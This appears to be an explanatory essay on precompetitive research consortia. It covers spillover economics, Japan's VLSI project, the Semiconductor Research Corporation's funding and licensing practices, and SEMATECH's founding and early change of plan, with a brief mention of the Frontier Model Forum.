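# Precompetitive research consortia: SEMATECH, the Semiconductor Research Corporation and the case for one in AI safety

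## Why rival firms pay for research together

A research consortium is an organisation that several firms fund and govern to do or buy research for all of them. The American chip industry set up two of the best known. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) has bought research from universities since 1982. SEMATECH, which 14 chip makers formed in 1987 and 1988, ran a shared factory, and the US Defense Department agreed to pay half the cost. Members of both kept competing for the same customers. In 2023 the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on the safety of the most capable AI systems. The chip makers' experience gives some idea of what such a body can expect from its members.

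The kind of research involved partly explains why a firm would pay for work that its rivals can also use.

### What "precompetitive" means

Precompetitive research is research whose results rival firms are willing to share because they compete on what they build with those results. Samuels (1987), in *Research Collaboration in Japan*, used "precompetitive" for joint work that creates or spreads knowledge that firms later put into products.

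Chip makers build their chips on thin discs of silicon, which can warp during manufacture and spoil the work. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) describes a Japanese laboratory where engineers from five competing companies studied warping together, because it troubled the people who designed the machines as much as those who ran the heat treatment. The companies still competed on price, speed and reliability, because customers choose memory chips for those qualities and not for the maker's understanding of warping.

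The same subject can stop being precompetitive, though. Once a firm has used its understanding of warping to design a heating schedule that gives it more working chips than its rivals get, the schedule is a trade secret. For this reason, Samuels expected firms to lose interest in cooperating as projects become products. He also cites a 1972 study of British research associations, which found that cooperation was weak both close to the product, where firms feared for their advantage, and very far from it, where they saw no use for the results. Rivals will therefore share research that falls between these extremes, and the boundaries shift as a technology matures.

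As research becomes more applied, two chip makers have less reason to work together, but a chip maker and its equipment supplier have more, since they do not sell the same thing.

### How a chip is made

A chip maker builds many identical chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, layer by layer, and cuts them apart at the end. Lithography prints each layer's pattern. The maker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and washes part of the film away. Other machines then etch the exposed surface or add material to it, and the cycle repeats for the next layer.

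Chipmakers can fit more circuitry on a chip by printing finer lines. In a 2003 volume on government support for the industry, the US National Academies attributed much of thirty years of progress to this steady shrinking. Printing finer lines eventually requires light of a shorter wavelength, and a new wavelength requires new machines and materials.

Chips are made on wafers in a factory called a fab. The fab's most important number is its yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a finished wafer costs $3,000 and carries 300 chips. At a yield of 30 percent, each good chip costs about $33, and at 90 percent, about $11. Engineers raise yield by tracking down faults one at a time on a running production line, and firms closely guard what they learn.

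Chip makers buy their machines from equipment suppliers. In *VLSI Revisited*, Sigurdson (2004) puts the 2003 market at about $21 billion for manufacturing equipment and $150 billion for chips. A supplier usually wants to sell the same machine to every chip maker, so a firm that helps a supplier improve a machine may also be helping its competitors.

### Two reasons to cooperate

A spillover is the gain that one firm's research brings to firms that did not pay for it. Economists measure it with a coefficient, β, between 0 and 1. At 0, a rival learns nothing from a firm's research, and at 1 it gains as much as if it had done the work itself. If two firms spend x₁ and x₂ on research, the first firm's effective research is x₁ + βx₂.

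Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, distinguish two motives for cooperating. The first is to coordinate spending. A firm that decides alone ignores the benefits of its research to other firms, so where these spillovers are large, it spends less than would be best for the industry. An agreement on budgets can correct this. The second is to share results, so that firms don't pay twice for the same knowledge. Sharing makes sense even without spillovers, because two firms that would each spend $10 million to learn the same fact can learn it for $10 million in total.

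Researchers disagree about whether joint research widens or narrows the range of ideas an industry tries. Samuels describes the older view that a joint programme replaces several independent attempts with one large attempt, possibly made with less effort. Letina and Schmutzler (2022) argue that a joint venture can widen the range when firms are short of money, because dropping duplicate projects frees funds for different ones. In their model, the venture helps innovation when product-market competition is weak or outside finance is hard to get.

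When firms share research results without coordinating their spending, each can free-ride by using the results and leaving others to pay for them. The effect is severe in the standard models. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) showed in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* that a joint venture whose members each choose their own contribution yields less technical improvement and higher prices than firms working separately. In the same model, consumers do best when the venture's members set their research budgets together.

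### A two-firm example

An invented pair of chip makers shows why. Nobody buys their chip at $200, and every million chips sold takes $2 off the price. A chip costs $64 to make. Effective research of X million dollars cuts that cost by √X dollars, so $100 million saves $10 a chip and a saving of $20 takes $400 million. The firms first settle their research budgets and then decide how many chips to produce. Each one's profit before research spending, in millions of dollars, works out as

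(136 + 2 × own saving − rival's saving)² ÷ 18

where 136 is the gap between $200 and $64. A firm's own saving counts double. Its rival's saving counts against it, because a cheaper rival produces more and pushes the price down.

With a spillover coefficient of 0.25, a research dollar has a weight of 1.75 for a firm working separately, which is 2 for the firm's own saving less 0.25 for the help it gives the rival. In a joint venture the rival gets the full benefit, so the weight drops to 2 − 1 = 1 if each partner sets its own budget to maximise its own profit. If the partners choose budgets that maximise their combined profit, they count the gain on both sides, and the weight is 2. Firms that coordinate budgets but keep their results to themselves subtract the harm that each does to the other, which leaves 1.25.

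| Arrangement | Weight of a research dollar | Each firm pays ($m) | Effective research per firm ($m) | Chip price | Each firm's profit after research ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 1.75 | 172 | 215 | $99.60 | 1,089 |
| Coordinated budgets, no sharing | 1.25 | 82 | 103 | $102.60 | 1,104 |
| Joint venture, each chooses its contribution | 1 | 32 | 64 | $104.00 | 1,120 |
| Joint venture, coordinated budgets | 2 | 145 | 289 | $98.00 | 1,156 |

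The uncoordinated venture produces the least research and the most expensive chip. Its members might still be content with it, because they save so much on laboratories that they earn more than they would apart. It is also unstable, because the result depends only on the firms' total spending of $64 million. If one firm already pays all of it, the other has no reason to add more, and it earns $1,152 million while the payer earns $1,088 million. Each firm would therefore prefer that the other pay, and binding dues are the obvious remedy.

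Coordination without sharing can raise or lower research. With a coefficient of 0.75 instead of 0.25, the order of the first two rows reverses, with separate firms reaching $103 million of effective research and coordinating firms $215 million. Flamm and Wang report the same pattern in the wider literature, where coordination alone raises research when spillovers are high and lowers it when they are low.

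These simplified models generally assume that every firm in the industry joins, that the spillover coefficient is fixed, and that no government adds money. A real consortium covers only some of its members' research, and they pursue the rest in secret, which is one reason economists later disagreed about what SEMATECH had achieved.

### Japan's VLSI project

American chip makers turned to cooperation because they had watched Japan. In 1975 Japanese firms expected IBM to bring out computers built on very large scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, the next generation of chips. Ruling-party politicians pressed the industry to pool its efforts, and the companies disliked the idea but went along to get the subsidies. From 1976 to 1980 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba ran a joint project that spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million). Sakakibara puts the government's share, paid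 as interest-free loans, at 43 percent, while the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts it at 60 percent.

About 100 researchers worked in a joint laboratory on NEC's premises. Most were assignees, employees whom a company lends to a consortium for a fixed time. The firms took half a year to agree on the location and about a year to agree on the topics. They confined the laboratory to "common and basic technology", mainly finer lithography and better silicon crystal, and did the applied work in two separate groups of companies that shared little information with each other. The laboratory's managers put people from different companies on the same team.

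The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications and three kinds of machine that draw circuit patterns with a beam of electrons. Japan's chip industry then overtook America's. By Sigurdson's figures, Japan had 53 percent of the world market in 1989 and America had 37 percent. Many observers linked Japan's lead to the project.

Nobody can observe what the five firms would have done without the project, so its share in their success is a guess, and there are reasons to doubt that it was large. Sigurdson reports that some company insiders thought only the equipment makers gained and that the participating firms' business departments gave the laboratory little support. The project's central technical bet was that chip makers would need electron beams in the 1980s, but that need receded as engineers kept improving lithography with ordinary light. According to the National Academies' account,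 most of the research took place in the members' own laboratories. Only 16 percent of the patent applications came from inventors at different companies working together. Sigurdson himself thinks the project gave the industry a tremendous boost, though he also credits Japanese firms' high yields and their ability to pay for new fabs with money from their other businesses.

Rival American firms that worked together risked an antitrust suit. Samuels noticed that a standard American economics textbook of 1970 had no index entry for "collaboration" but listed 26 pages under "collusion". The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the risk of a suit by requiring courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemn it automatically. A venture that registered with the government owed only actual damages if it lost a suit, instead of the usual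 triple damages. The Act protected joint research but not price fixing.

### When Japanese consortia worked

The best evidence on whether the Japanese model worked in general comes from Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002). The study covers about 145 consortia with usable data that the Japanese government sponsored from 1980 to 1992. It counts members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the joint work, and compares members with similar firms that stayed out. Simple comparisons showed large gains, but the strictest ones, which allow for lasting differences between firms, showed a gain of about 5 percent in US patents.

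Some consortia did better than others, broadly as the theory predicts. Members gained more when their existing patents were in similar technical fields, so that each could use what the others learned, and this result held in every test. They gained less when they sold competing products, but that effect faded in the strictest test. Consortia that did more basic research also did better, based on a survey of Japanese research managers that covered only part of the sample. The size of a consortium's budget made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this to suggest that design matters more than money, but say their budget figures may be too rough to show an effect.

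The timing of the gains suggests that members also held back some of their discoveries. Their lead over outsiders levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were closing, and then grew again. For many of these consortia, the government had required that the consortium, not the inventing firm, own patents from the joint work. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms waited until the consortium had ended so they could patent useful discoveries in their own names, but the same pattern would appear if firms simply needed those years to apply the shared knowledge in their own research.

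## 1982 onward: how the Semiconductor Research Corporation buys and steers university research

American chip makers began their shared research by pooling money in SRC, which spends it on university contracts. Professors and graduate students do the work. Unlike Japan's VLSI project, SRC has no laboratory, so no member has to send engineers to work among competitors. Members also make fewer joint discoveries that they might be tempted to hold back, as Japanese firms may have done.

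### Why the industry turned to universities

American semiconductor companies formed the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977 to work on common environmental problems, according to Rea, Brooks and colleagues (1997) in *The Semiconductor Industry*. According to Warren in *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, the Association founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in 1982 because Japanese firms had made large gains since the late 1970s and American companies were finding their own research laboratories increasingly expensive.

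Erich Bloch, a vice-president of IBM, chaired the new body, according to the Computer History Museum's *1978*, an entry on research consortia in data storage. Bloch later became director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research. Larry Sumney ran SRC from its earliest days and was still its president in 2007, when his *Collaborative Research in Semiconductors* named its "founding fathers" as Bloch, Intel's co-founder Robert Noyce and Jack Kilby, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing the integrated circuit. Sumney's list of SRC's purposes begins with pooling funds and choosing relevant research directions, and also includes training skilled people.

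Training mattered to SRC from the start. The Chip History Center's tribute *Larry Sumney* claims that no university taught semiconductors as a discipline when he started. That is probably an exaggeration, but SRC did treat the supply of engineers as half of its job. The abstract of an early-1990s NSF grant to SRC, reproduced on Grantome, lists two missions: identifying the science the industry needs and strengthening its skilled workforce.

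The fullest account of SRC's methods is its own 2011 reply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that was planning to fund industry consortia and had asked for advice on their design. The reply, *Request for Information on How To Structure Proposed New Program*, covers SRC's rules, contracts and sources of money. SRC pointed out that American universities did 56 percent of the country's basic research in 2008, while businesses did 17 percent. It added that universities also train scientists as they do research, which in its view doubles the value of each dollar.

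SRC urged NIST to favour consortia managed by independent non-profits with a record of running university research. SRC fits that description, so it had a stake in the advice. It had little reason to misdescribe its own rules, but its claims about its results need more caution.

### Dues and votes

SRC did not tell NIST what any member paid, but it did explain how companies' share of research costs varied. In 2011 SRC ran three semiconductor programmes, each with its own fee structure. Companies paid almost the whole cost of research they expected to use within three to five years, 50 to 60 percent when the expected use was five to ten years away, and 15 to 30 percent when it was more than ten years away. Government agencies covered most of the rest.

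SRC defended the low share for the most distant research on practical grounds. Companies asked to pay more would probably have stayed out, because the benefits were too remote to justify the cost. Companies that paid nothing would not have participated seriously or steadily. This fits the British evidence that Samuels cited, in which firms cooperated only weakly on research far from any product. SRC's reasoning also suggests that dues, besides raising money, give companies a reason to send good people to a programme's meetings.

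A member of the long-range programme could recover part of its fee by lending a researcher full time. SRC needed a minimum number of members, typically four, to start a programme. It dropped its membership category for small businesses because they wanted research that would be useful sooner and apply more narrowly to their own business, and neither side found the arrangement worthwhile. SRC at first admitted only American companies but later opened its nearest-term programme to foreign ones, arguing that American firms also gain when the whole global industry can support the research they need.

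SRC advised NIST that each funding member should have one vote in choosing research and that members should aim for full consensus. It also thought that a member's contribution should depend partly on its size, so a large company would pay more than a small one without getting more formal say. Equal votes presumably reassure smaller members that the biggest firm cannot steer the programme toward its own needs, and seeking consensus gives each company a chance to object to a project that would mainly help a rival.

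A board that includes representatives of member companies oversees SRC. Under the board, groups of technical experts from the member firms divide up the budget and choose the projects, while SRC's own staff handle the money and the contracts. Members can also lend people to SRC as programme managers. Organisations that receive research money generally cannot be members, since they would be voting on their own funding.

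SRC's research funding grew steadily, though the published totals are hard to reconcile. By the early 1990s SRC had committed more than $150 million, according to the NSF abstract. NC State University put the total at more than half a billion dollars by 2004. In 2007 the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted in the Chip History Center's *SRC 25th Anniversary*, said it was approaching a billion. The totals may count different money, since SRC tracks outside funds it manages, outside funds a partner pays directly to a university for joint work, and money a third party spends on SRC's advice.

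The billion dollars SRC spent in its first 25 years is small beside the companies' own research. SRC told NIST that American chip makers had about half of a $300 billion world market and spent 17 percent of revenue on research and development, or about $25 billion a year. At that rate, the billion dollars would pay for about two weeks of their research and development. The money mattered far more in universities. According to the NSF abstract, SRC supported more than half of all generic research on silicon, presumably meaning research in American universities, so its list of problems carried great weight with professors in the field.

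### From a list of problems to a contract

Each round begins with research needs, a list of the problems that member firms will fund university researchers to work on. According to *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, Boise State University's guide for its staff, members both write the needs and choose the research that best meets them.

In 2011 SRC planned its calls for proposals using the chip industry's roadmap, a schedule of technical targets that more than a thousand experts updated every year. It also used the roadmap to compare the research each target required with what companies and governments were already spending. More recent calls, including the 2024 round, have followed a newer industry plan for chips and their packaging (Silicon Semiconductor, *Semiconductor Research Corporation announces 2024 call for research*, 2024).

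Members needed another method for problems too far off to schedule. One SRC programme, the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, looked for a device that could eventually replace the transistor, the switch used to build chip circuits. SRC and NSF held workshops for companies, academics and government officials between 2003 and 2005 to decide what to look for. These workshops and others run by the trade association produced 13 research directions, and the programme began with five.

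SRC warned NIST that even after competitors had written a roadmap together, it was very hard to persuade them to cooperate on the research in it. It thought cooperation was much more likely when the chief executive or chief technology officer of each founding company backed the idea. It also called a specific list of research problems essential, because members who have already agreed on the problems can discuss proposals without arguing again about what to study.

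SRC then publishes the list and invites proposals. Two SRC calls from 2023 followed the same steps. The *Artificial Intelligence Hardware (AIHW) Call for Research* covered chips that run AI software, and the *Logic & Memory Devices (LMD) Call for Research* covered the devices that compute and store data.

| Step | AI hardware | Logic and memory |
|---|---|---|
| SRC publishes the call | 3 April 2023 | 1 May 2023 |
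| Researchers submit a one-page outline | 1 May | 31 May |
| SRC invites full proposals | 8 June | 20 July |
| Researchers submit full proposals | 5 July | 17 August |
| SRC notifies the winners | 18 August | 6 October |
| Work begins | 1 January 2024 | 1 January 2024 |
| Expected funding per project | $105,000 a year | $150,000 a year |

The one-page outline must list the code of each research need the project would address. It describes what the researchers can finish in three years and how the results would help member companies. It must also disclose any existing patent that could stop members from using the results. A single page takes a professor little time to write, so little work is lost if the application fails. SRC limits each researcher to two outlines.

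In 2023 SRC ranked scientific merit first among its selection criteria, novelty and impact second, and a project's contribution to a more diverse student body third. Environmental effects and the researchers' abilities and costs ranked lower. In its advice to NIST, SRC had listed relevance to an identified need first. The 2023 ranking omits relevance, probably because an outline that matches no listed need already has little chance of selection.

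Winners sign a contract for several years, but SRC commits money for only the first 12 months. Each AI hardware project would receive about $315,000 over three years, including university overheads. SRC expects that to support one or more students and the professor's supervision. It requires the professor to put students on the project from the start and to hold a call with the member companies' contacts every four to eight weeks. In the AI hardware programme, a team that has billed less than 90 percent of its award by the yearly renewal gets less the next year, and SRC does not give teams extra time to spend what is left.

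Each year the professors and students present their work to people from the member companies, who then confer among themselves and give the researchers feedback. Technical experts at the member firms also review each project annually for relevance and satisfactory progress, and the members use these reviews to decide whether to renew it. SRC prefers three-year projects because three years covers most of a doctoral student's research. That length also lets SRC replace about a third of its projects each year. Yearly renewal lets members quickly drop a disappointing project, but the professor may then have to find other money for a student halfway through a degree.

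The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative had to abandon whole lines of research, and by the end of its first phase it had cut several dozen candidate switches to about ten. Companies had chosen several measures of a good switch, such as speed and energy use, and compared every candidate on them. SRC told the researchers that it was using the comparison as "a tool, not a weapon", and at first it did use the scores to help improve every workable candidate. Professors who led the initiative's university centres could also stop projects and start others as results came in, because SRC wanted companies to guide the work without choosing every path. When a contract ends, researchers can apply again under a new call.

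### How results enter member firms

Member companies have their most frequent contact with university researchers through liaisons, employees who sign up to follow a project. SRC asks liaisons to comment on the work as it proceeds, mentor the students, and pass results to colleagues who can use them. Liaisons can also supply samples or give a university team access to company equipment it has no equivalent for. According to SRC's document *SRC Liaison Program*, many also sit on students' thesis committees, and mentoring often leads to internships. SRC leaves the details to each company, so the value of the scheme depends heavily on the liaison. An engineer who joins every call and knows whom to contact within their own company will bring back much more than one who signs up and forgets about it.

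Companies can follow the research more closely by sending their own researchers to campus. In the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, these assignees worked alongside professors and students at selected universities, passed promising ideas to their own laboratories and the other member companies, and recruited good students.

Members also see results early. A protected website gives them interim reports, conference presentations and unpublished papers, and SRC runs online seminars. SRC requires professors to submit drafts at least 60 days before publication, but a liaison may hear of a finding through regular calls and interim reports long before anyone writes a paper about it. Sumney also saw an advantage in SRC bringing the separate projects together, because members can see how they fit while outsiders see them one at a time.

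Researchers can publish their work once SRC has had the chance to protect any invention. Companies that pay no dues can read the papers too, so SRC can survive only if members' other benefits are worth the fee. Members get early news of results, contact with students, a say in which problems are studied and the legal right to use the inventions.

### Who owns the inventions

SRC's standard contract gives the university ownership of whatever its own researchers invent, and gives every member company a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence. If a university and a member company invent something together, they share ownership, and the other members still get their licences.

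When a student on an SRC contract invents something, such as a cleaner way to etch silicon, the university owns the invention. If SRC's members think it is worth patenting, SRC pays for the patent and every member may use the invention. If not, the university can apply for a patent itself. In both cases the university may sell licences to companies outside SRC, though these are usually non-exclusive. An outsider can sometimes buy an exclusive licence, typically by compensating the consortium, but the members keep their licences.

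The free licence prevents a university or a rival from charging a member, years later, for using research that the member helped to fund. SRC also looks for older patents that could block the use of new results. It offers to negotiate for rights to those patents and may refuse to fund the research if it cannot get the rights.

SRC conceded to NIST that this arrangement would suit some other industries less well, such as pharmaceuticals and software, where companies may want exclusive rights even to early university research. SRC's answer was to choose topics from the start that do not require exclusivity, which limits the research a consortium can usefully fund.

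The same licences can make an invention harder to sell to anyone else. If a start-up wanted to develop the etching method, many of its most likely customers could already use it for free. The start-up might also have to deal with both the university, which owns the patent, and SRC, which usually holds an option on an exclusive licence. SRC and North Carolina State University later announced an experiment that seems to address this problem. For inventions that both selected, they would combine their rights and license them to SRC as one package, which they expected to be worth more commercially than rights under the standard model.

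The scheme was optional, and SRC kept its standard contract, which it told NIST had worked well for three decades. Ordinary SRC contracts had not prevented start-ups. By 2011 nearly 20 companies had grown out of SRC research, and many of them sold services to chip makers, including SRC's members. Member firms thus bought some results from new companies that had done the development work the university could not.

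### Why students may matter most

SRC told NIST that hiring its students is "in some sense the most effective form of technology transfer". A new engineer brings skills and knowledge that a report leaves out, including which approaches failed. SRC's practices fit this view. It tells hiring managers at member companies which students are about to graduate and holds an annual conference where students present their work to company recruiters. Professors who accept a contract agree to help member companies meet and hire their students. SRC's help page for members, *How-Tos for Industry*, also covers finding SRC students on LinkedIn.

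Member companies also benefit from the students sooner than from the research. SRC examined several commercial technologies that drew on its research and found that 10 to 12 years typically passed between discovery and use in a product. A student who starts a doctorate on the same project can be working at a member company within a few years. Research managers who have to justify their dues each year can therefore point to hires long before they can point to a product.

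Three innovation researchers read SRC's documents and interviewed 19 people to find out how it used its resources. In a case study published in 2014, they concluded that SRC had kept its members satisfied by training thousands of graduate students for jobs in member companies, funding precompetitive research that met industry's requirements, and keeping its overheads low. They thought other research funders, including the federal government, might be able to copy its flexible funding and the frequent contact between companies and researchers.

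The interviews are good evidence of how SRC works but weaker evidence of what its members gained from it. Nine of the 19 people interviewed worked for SRC, including Sumney, eight came from industry and two were professors. Two of the SRC staff, Celia Merzbacher and Jeffrey Welser, were also the named contacts for the submission to NIST, so the two accounts overlap. The researchers did not compare member firms with similar firms outside SRC, as Branstetter and Sakakibara did for Japan. People with a long involvement in SRC can explain why they value it, but they cannot know what their companies would have achieved without it.

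Neither account is a ranking by the companies themselves. SRC surveys its members every year on the research and the management, but it did not give NIST the results. The claim that students are the most valuable benefit therefore rests on SRC's opinion, the interviews, and how much effort SRC and its members put into recruitment.

SRC reported that about two-thirds of its students took jobs after graduation with a member company or in academia. It did not separate the two, so the share that members hired is unknown. If the two-thirds figure held for all of the more than 5,500 students who had taken part by 2007, about 3,700 went to members or universities. The billion dollars comes to roughly $180,000 per student, although that money also paid for the research.

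SRC-funded students who entered academia still benefited the companies, since some became professors with SRC contracts of their own and trained more students. Many of the others might have joined chip makers without SRC's support, because people who spend years studying silicon tend to look for work in the industry that uses it. The strongest argument that SRC made a difference is that it funded so much of the university research on silicon. Without its money, there would probably have been fewer places for students in the subject, and some would have specialised in something else.

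SRC also linked itself to the industry's recovery, telling NIST that American chip makers had been losing market share for years before 1982 and had since climbed back to about half of the world market. This timing is weak evidence that SRC helped. Japan still had the larger share in 1989, seven years after SRC began. By SRC's own estimate, the first discoveries it paid for would not have reached products until about 1992 to 1994, so its research can have had little to do with any earlier recovery. Its graduates could have helped sooner, but by the late 1980s the industry's leaders had decided that university research would not be enough and were building a factory together.

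## 1987 to 1992: SEMATECH is founded and changes its plan

By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms were making better and cheaper memory chips than American firms, and university research was too slow to close the gap. SEMATECH was an attempt to catch up by sharing a factory. Within a year of opening the factory, the consortium had begun to shift its money to equipment suppliers.

### How American firms lost the memory market

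American-owned firms' share of the world's integrated circuit production fell from about three-quarters in 1975 to 55 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from 15 to 40 percent. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), a Congressional Budget Office report, gives these figures. The worst losses were in dynamic random access memories (DRAMs), the chips that hold a computer's working data, which are simple to design but very hard to make cheaply. By 1986 Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American-owned companies still making DRAMs for sale, according to *DRAM Scam*, a 1992 article in *Reason* magazine that was hostile to SEMATECH. IBM and AT&T also made them, but for their own use.

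Japanese factories had pulled ahead on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In 1981, yield was 55 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Japan. By 1986, it was 60 percent in the United States and 75 percent in Japan. At the 1986 yields, if a wafer of 300 chips cost $3,000, each working chip cost about $16.70 in the United States and $13.30 in Japan. The estimates came from the market research firm VLSI Research and appear in *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO audited federal programmes for Congress and reported on SEMATECH regularly.

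A worldwide slump made the American losses look worse than they were. American chip production fell 19.4 percent between 1984 and 1985, while world production fell 13.2 percent. Webre estimated that about two-thirds of the American decline would have happened even if every country had kept its share of world production. American firms also kept a large lead in microprocessors, the chips that run computers.

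Industry leaders still worried, because many of them believed a firm learned to make everything else by making DRAMs. The chip repeats one simple cell hundreds of thousands of times and factories make it by the million, so engineers can quickly find and correct faults. Webre pointed out that other memory chips could serve the same purpose, and that many American firms still made those. In 1986 the US government obtained a trade agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips. The industry next asked for research money.

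### The case put to Congress

In December 1985 the Defense Department asked the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises it, what the industry's troubles meant for weapons. The board's task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found Japan ahead in 12, the United States ahead in five and the two level in eight, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). The task force's February 1987 report recommended that the department spend $200 million a year for five years on an institute for chip manufacturing. Reason noted that the panel included people from companies that later joined SEMATECH, so the industry helped make the recommendation it benefited from.

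The Semiconductor Industry Association had meanwhile set up its own task force to plan a consortium. Under an early plan, the consortium would have made DRAMs for sale. According to Reason, the remaining American DRAM makers did not want a new competitor, and IBM feared that it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did. The planners settled on research, and SEMATECH's by-laws forbade it to sell chips.

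Webre assessed this second version in September 1987, when it was a six-year plan costing about $250 million a year. He thought it aimed at a real weakness, because chip makers spent about $2 billion a year on research and only 10 to 15 percent of that went to manufacturing. He attributed the imbalance to imitation, citing a study of market leadership in new chips. Firms that introduced a radically new device kept their lead in three-quarters of cases, while firms that introduced an improved version of an existing device kept it in only about a third. Firms therefore had good reason to invest in new designs and neglect the small improvements on which low-cost manufacturing depends.

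Most of the 700 or so American equipment suppliers had sales of less than $20 million a year and could not wait a decade for research to pay off, so they did not fill the gap. Webre estimated that SEMATECH would raise U.S. spending on commercial chip-manufacturing research by about a third.

He did not expect it to bring back the market share of the 1970s. Japanese chip makers would keep improving. Part of their success came from selling to Japan's thriving electronics companies, which SEMATECH could not change. Producers in Korea and elsewhere were also entering the market.

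Webre worried most that the design might let results spread too quickly. Suppliers would build them into machines sold abroad, and American chip makers would use them in their foreign plants. He also doubted that the members would stay together once business improved. Operation Leapfrog, a similar venture the industry planned in 1981 and 1982, had fallen apart in the boom of 1983 and 1984. A single programme could also bet on the wrong technology, although Webre thought firms acting alone would probably not have spent as much. As a matter of policy, the Budget Office made no recommendation.

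### The deal with the Defense Department

Fourteen companies incorporated SEMATECH as a non-profit in August 1987: AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 percent of American chip-making capacity. In December Congress authorised the Defense Department to join. The department would provide $100 million a year, half of what the Defense Science Board had asked for, over an expected five years. The law limited the combined federal, state and local contribution to half the cost. By the end of 1991 the members had paid in $393 million and DARPA, the department's research agency, $370 million.

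The Defense Department was chosen partly because it had the money. A former Commerce Department official told GAO that no other agency had enough money to spare, and that only national security could justify federal support for a private consortium. The department handed oversight to DARPA, whose programme manager sat on SEMATECH's board without a vote.

Before DARPA signed an agreement in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise clearer milestones and to set aside a fifth of the budget for projects involving outside organisations and the member companies. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that the agency had not tried to steer the work toward defence. Congress had also created an advisory council of officials and business leaders to guide the consortium, but nearly two years later it had not met, because the Defense Department had not sent the President names for the council's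 seven industry seats.

SEMATECH chose Austin, Texas, for its factory after inviting every state to bid. The University of Texas provided the site, an office building and a warehouse. The warehouse became the factory, which opened in November 1988.

### What members paid

Each SEMATECH member paid annual dues of 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). A company that mainly bought chips for its own products could base its dues on the value of its purchases instead. Members committed to full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving.

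Firms with sales below $100 million paid the minimum, and firms with sales above $1.5 billion paid the maximum. The last column below compares the dues with a typical research budget, using the 12.3 percent of sales that American firms selling chips on the open market spent on research in 1989.

| Yearly chip sales | 1 percent of sales | Dues owed | Dues as a share of sales | Dues as a share of a typical research budget |
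|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2 percent | 16 percent |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1 percent | 8 percent |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million | 0.5 percent | 4 percent |

The smallest firm in the table pays four times the rate of the largest. Webre had described a looser limit, under which no company could provide more than 15 percent of total funding. On a $250 million budget, that limit would be $37.5 million, so the firm with $3 billion in sales would have paid its full $30 million, twice what it pays under the final rule.

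Besides paying dues, members lent engineers to Austin, usually for two years. Executives at smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fee or spare their best people. A company that joined late also owed back dues for every year since SEMATECH began. One with sales of $50 million that joined in 1992 would have owed at least $4 million for 1988 to 1991, plus $1 million for 1992.

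SEMATECH told GAO that its dues were fair to large and small firms because each company had one vote on the board, the maximum kept the largest firms from dominating, and every member had equal access to the results. These reasons justify the maximum better than the minimum, since equal votes are no reason to charge a small firm twice the rate of a medium-sized one. The minimum presumably kept very small firms from buying the results of a $200 million programme for a token sum. In practice, access was not entirely equal, because the number of engineers a member could send generally depended on how much it paid.

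SEMATECH imposed back dues on late joiners to stop firms from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded before paying for it. Its board agreed in principle to drop the back dues after 1992, but had not changed the agreement because no firm had seriously applied to join.

Only American-owned firms could join, so a foreign company's American plant did not qualify. In 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese applicant. Irwin and Klenow name Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, names NEC, which had a plant in the United States. Both had good sources, since Irwin and Klenow drew heavily on an article co-written by SEMATECH's chairman, and Flamm was a Defense Department official who later helped to shape policy on the consortium. SEMATECH may have refused both companies. Members could still form joint ventures with foreign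 firms, which gave Japanese companies an indirect route to some of the results.

### From running a factory to paying suppliers

SEMATECH's first plan had three phases, in which it would print lines as fine as 0.8, 0.5 and then 0.35 microns (millionths of a metre) on a chip. SEMATECH aimed to match Japan in the second phase and overtake it in the third. Members would copy the working manufacturing process into their own fabs.

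To save time, the consortium began with technology from its members. AT&T supplied the process for a small, fast memory chip, and IBM supplied the process for a DRAM. SEMATECH completed its first AT&T chips on 27 March 1989, three days ahead of schedule. But AT&T considered its process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not give the other members the detailed data they needed to make full use of the work. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that raising the yield further would therefore not have helped them.

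That spring SEMATECH cut the first phase back to only the later steps in making the IBM chip. Managers told GAO that they lacked the resources for everything in the earlier plans and that some of the work would not have helped members. In May they reorganised the staff into project teams, many of which worked on particular machines. The chief operating officer said that making wafers from start to finish duplicated what members already did. SEMATECH postponed its target for 0.5 microns by a year, to the end of 1991, and its target for 0.35 microns to the middle of 1993.

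Reason treated the change as an admission that the factory had failed. It argued that private firms had been selling chips with 0.8-micron lines since 1986, so SEMATECH had spent public money to repeat their work. That date is doubtful, at least for memory chips. Webre wrote in September 1987 that only the most advanced DRAMs had reached 0.8 microns and none was yet in mass production.

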